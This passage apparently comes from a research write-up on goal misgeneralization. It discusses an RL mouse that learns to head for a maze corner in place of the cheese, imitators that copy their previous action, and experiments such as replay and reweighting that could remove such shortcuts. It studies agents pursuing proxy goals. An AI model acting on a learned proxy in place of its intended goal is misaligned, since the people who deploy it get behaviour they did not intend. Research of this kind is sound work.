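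It would help to know when the replay methods first found disambiguating mazes. At the lowest α, the first one would appear on average after about 390 rounds of learning, roughly 6 per cent of the way through the run. By then the mouse might already have been heading for the corner, in which case replay reversed an established habit, or it might still have been exploring enough to find the cheese by accident. The scores from the end of training don't show which happened.

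### Giving rare examples more weight

A simpler experiment would give the rare examples more weight in training without collecting new experience. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) uses this method to counter a related shortcut in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions.

An expert driver usually does the same thing from one moment to the next, so an imitator can predict most of the driver's actions by repeating the previous one, without looking at the road. This rule fails at the rare moments when the driver does something different, such as when a traffic light changes. These moments play a role similar to that of disambiguating mazes.

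The method first trains a simple model to predict each action from previous actions alone. Where this model makes a large error, repeating the last action was probably wrong, so the method gives that example more weight when training the imitator. This raises the shortcut's average error and makes it less likely to count as a good solution.

*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) compared reweighting with two other methods in a driving simulator. A standard imitator repeated its previous action and ignored the current scene in nearly half of cases. Reweighting reduced the problem but didn't remove it, while the paper's own method reduced the figure to about 16 per cent. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but it is still evidence that extra weight alone can weaken a shortcut without eliminating it.

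Unlike the mouse, an imitation learner sees an expert demonstrate the correct action every time, so it never lacks successes to learn from. The driving result therefore can't show whether a lack of successes keeps the mouse going to the corner. It also can't distinguish tolerance from a weak gradient, because giving an example ten times the weight increases both its share of the average error and its effect on each update.

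Researchers could separate the effects of weight and practice in the maze worlds. With α at 1 per cent, they could train one group of mice on the usual mixture but multiply each disambiguating maze's contribution to the PPO update by ten. A second group could get about ten times as many disambiguating mazes, with each one's contribution divided by ten. Extra weight would make the proxy score worse on the training objective without giving the mouse more chances to find the cheese. Extra practice would give it more chances without making the proxy score worse. If only the mice with extra practice stopped going to the corner, too few successful attempts would be the likelier reason the proxy had persisted. If only those with extra weight stopped, tolerance or dilution would be likelier.
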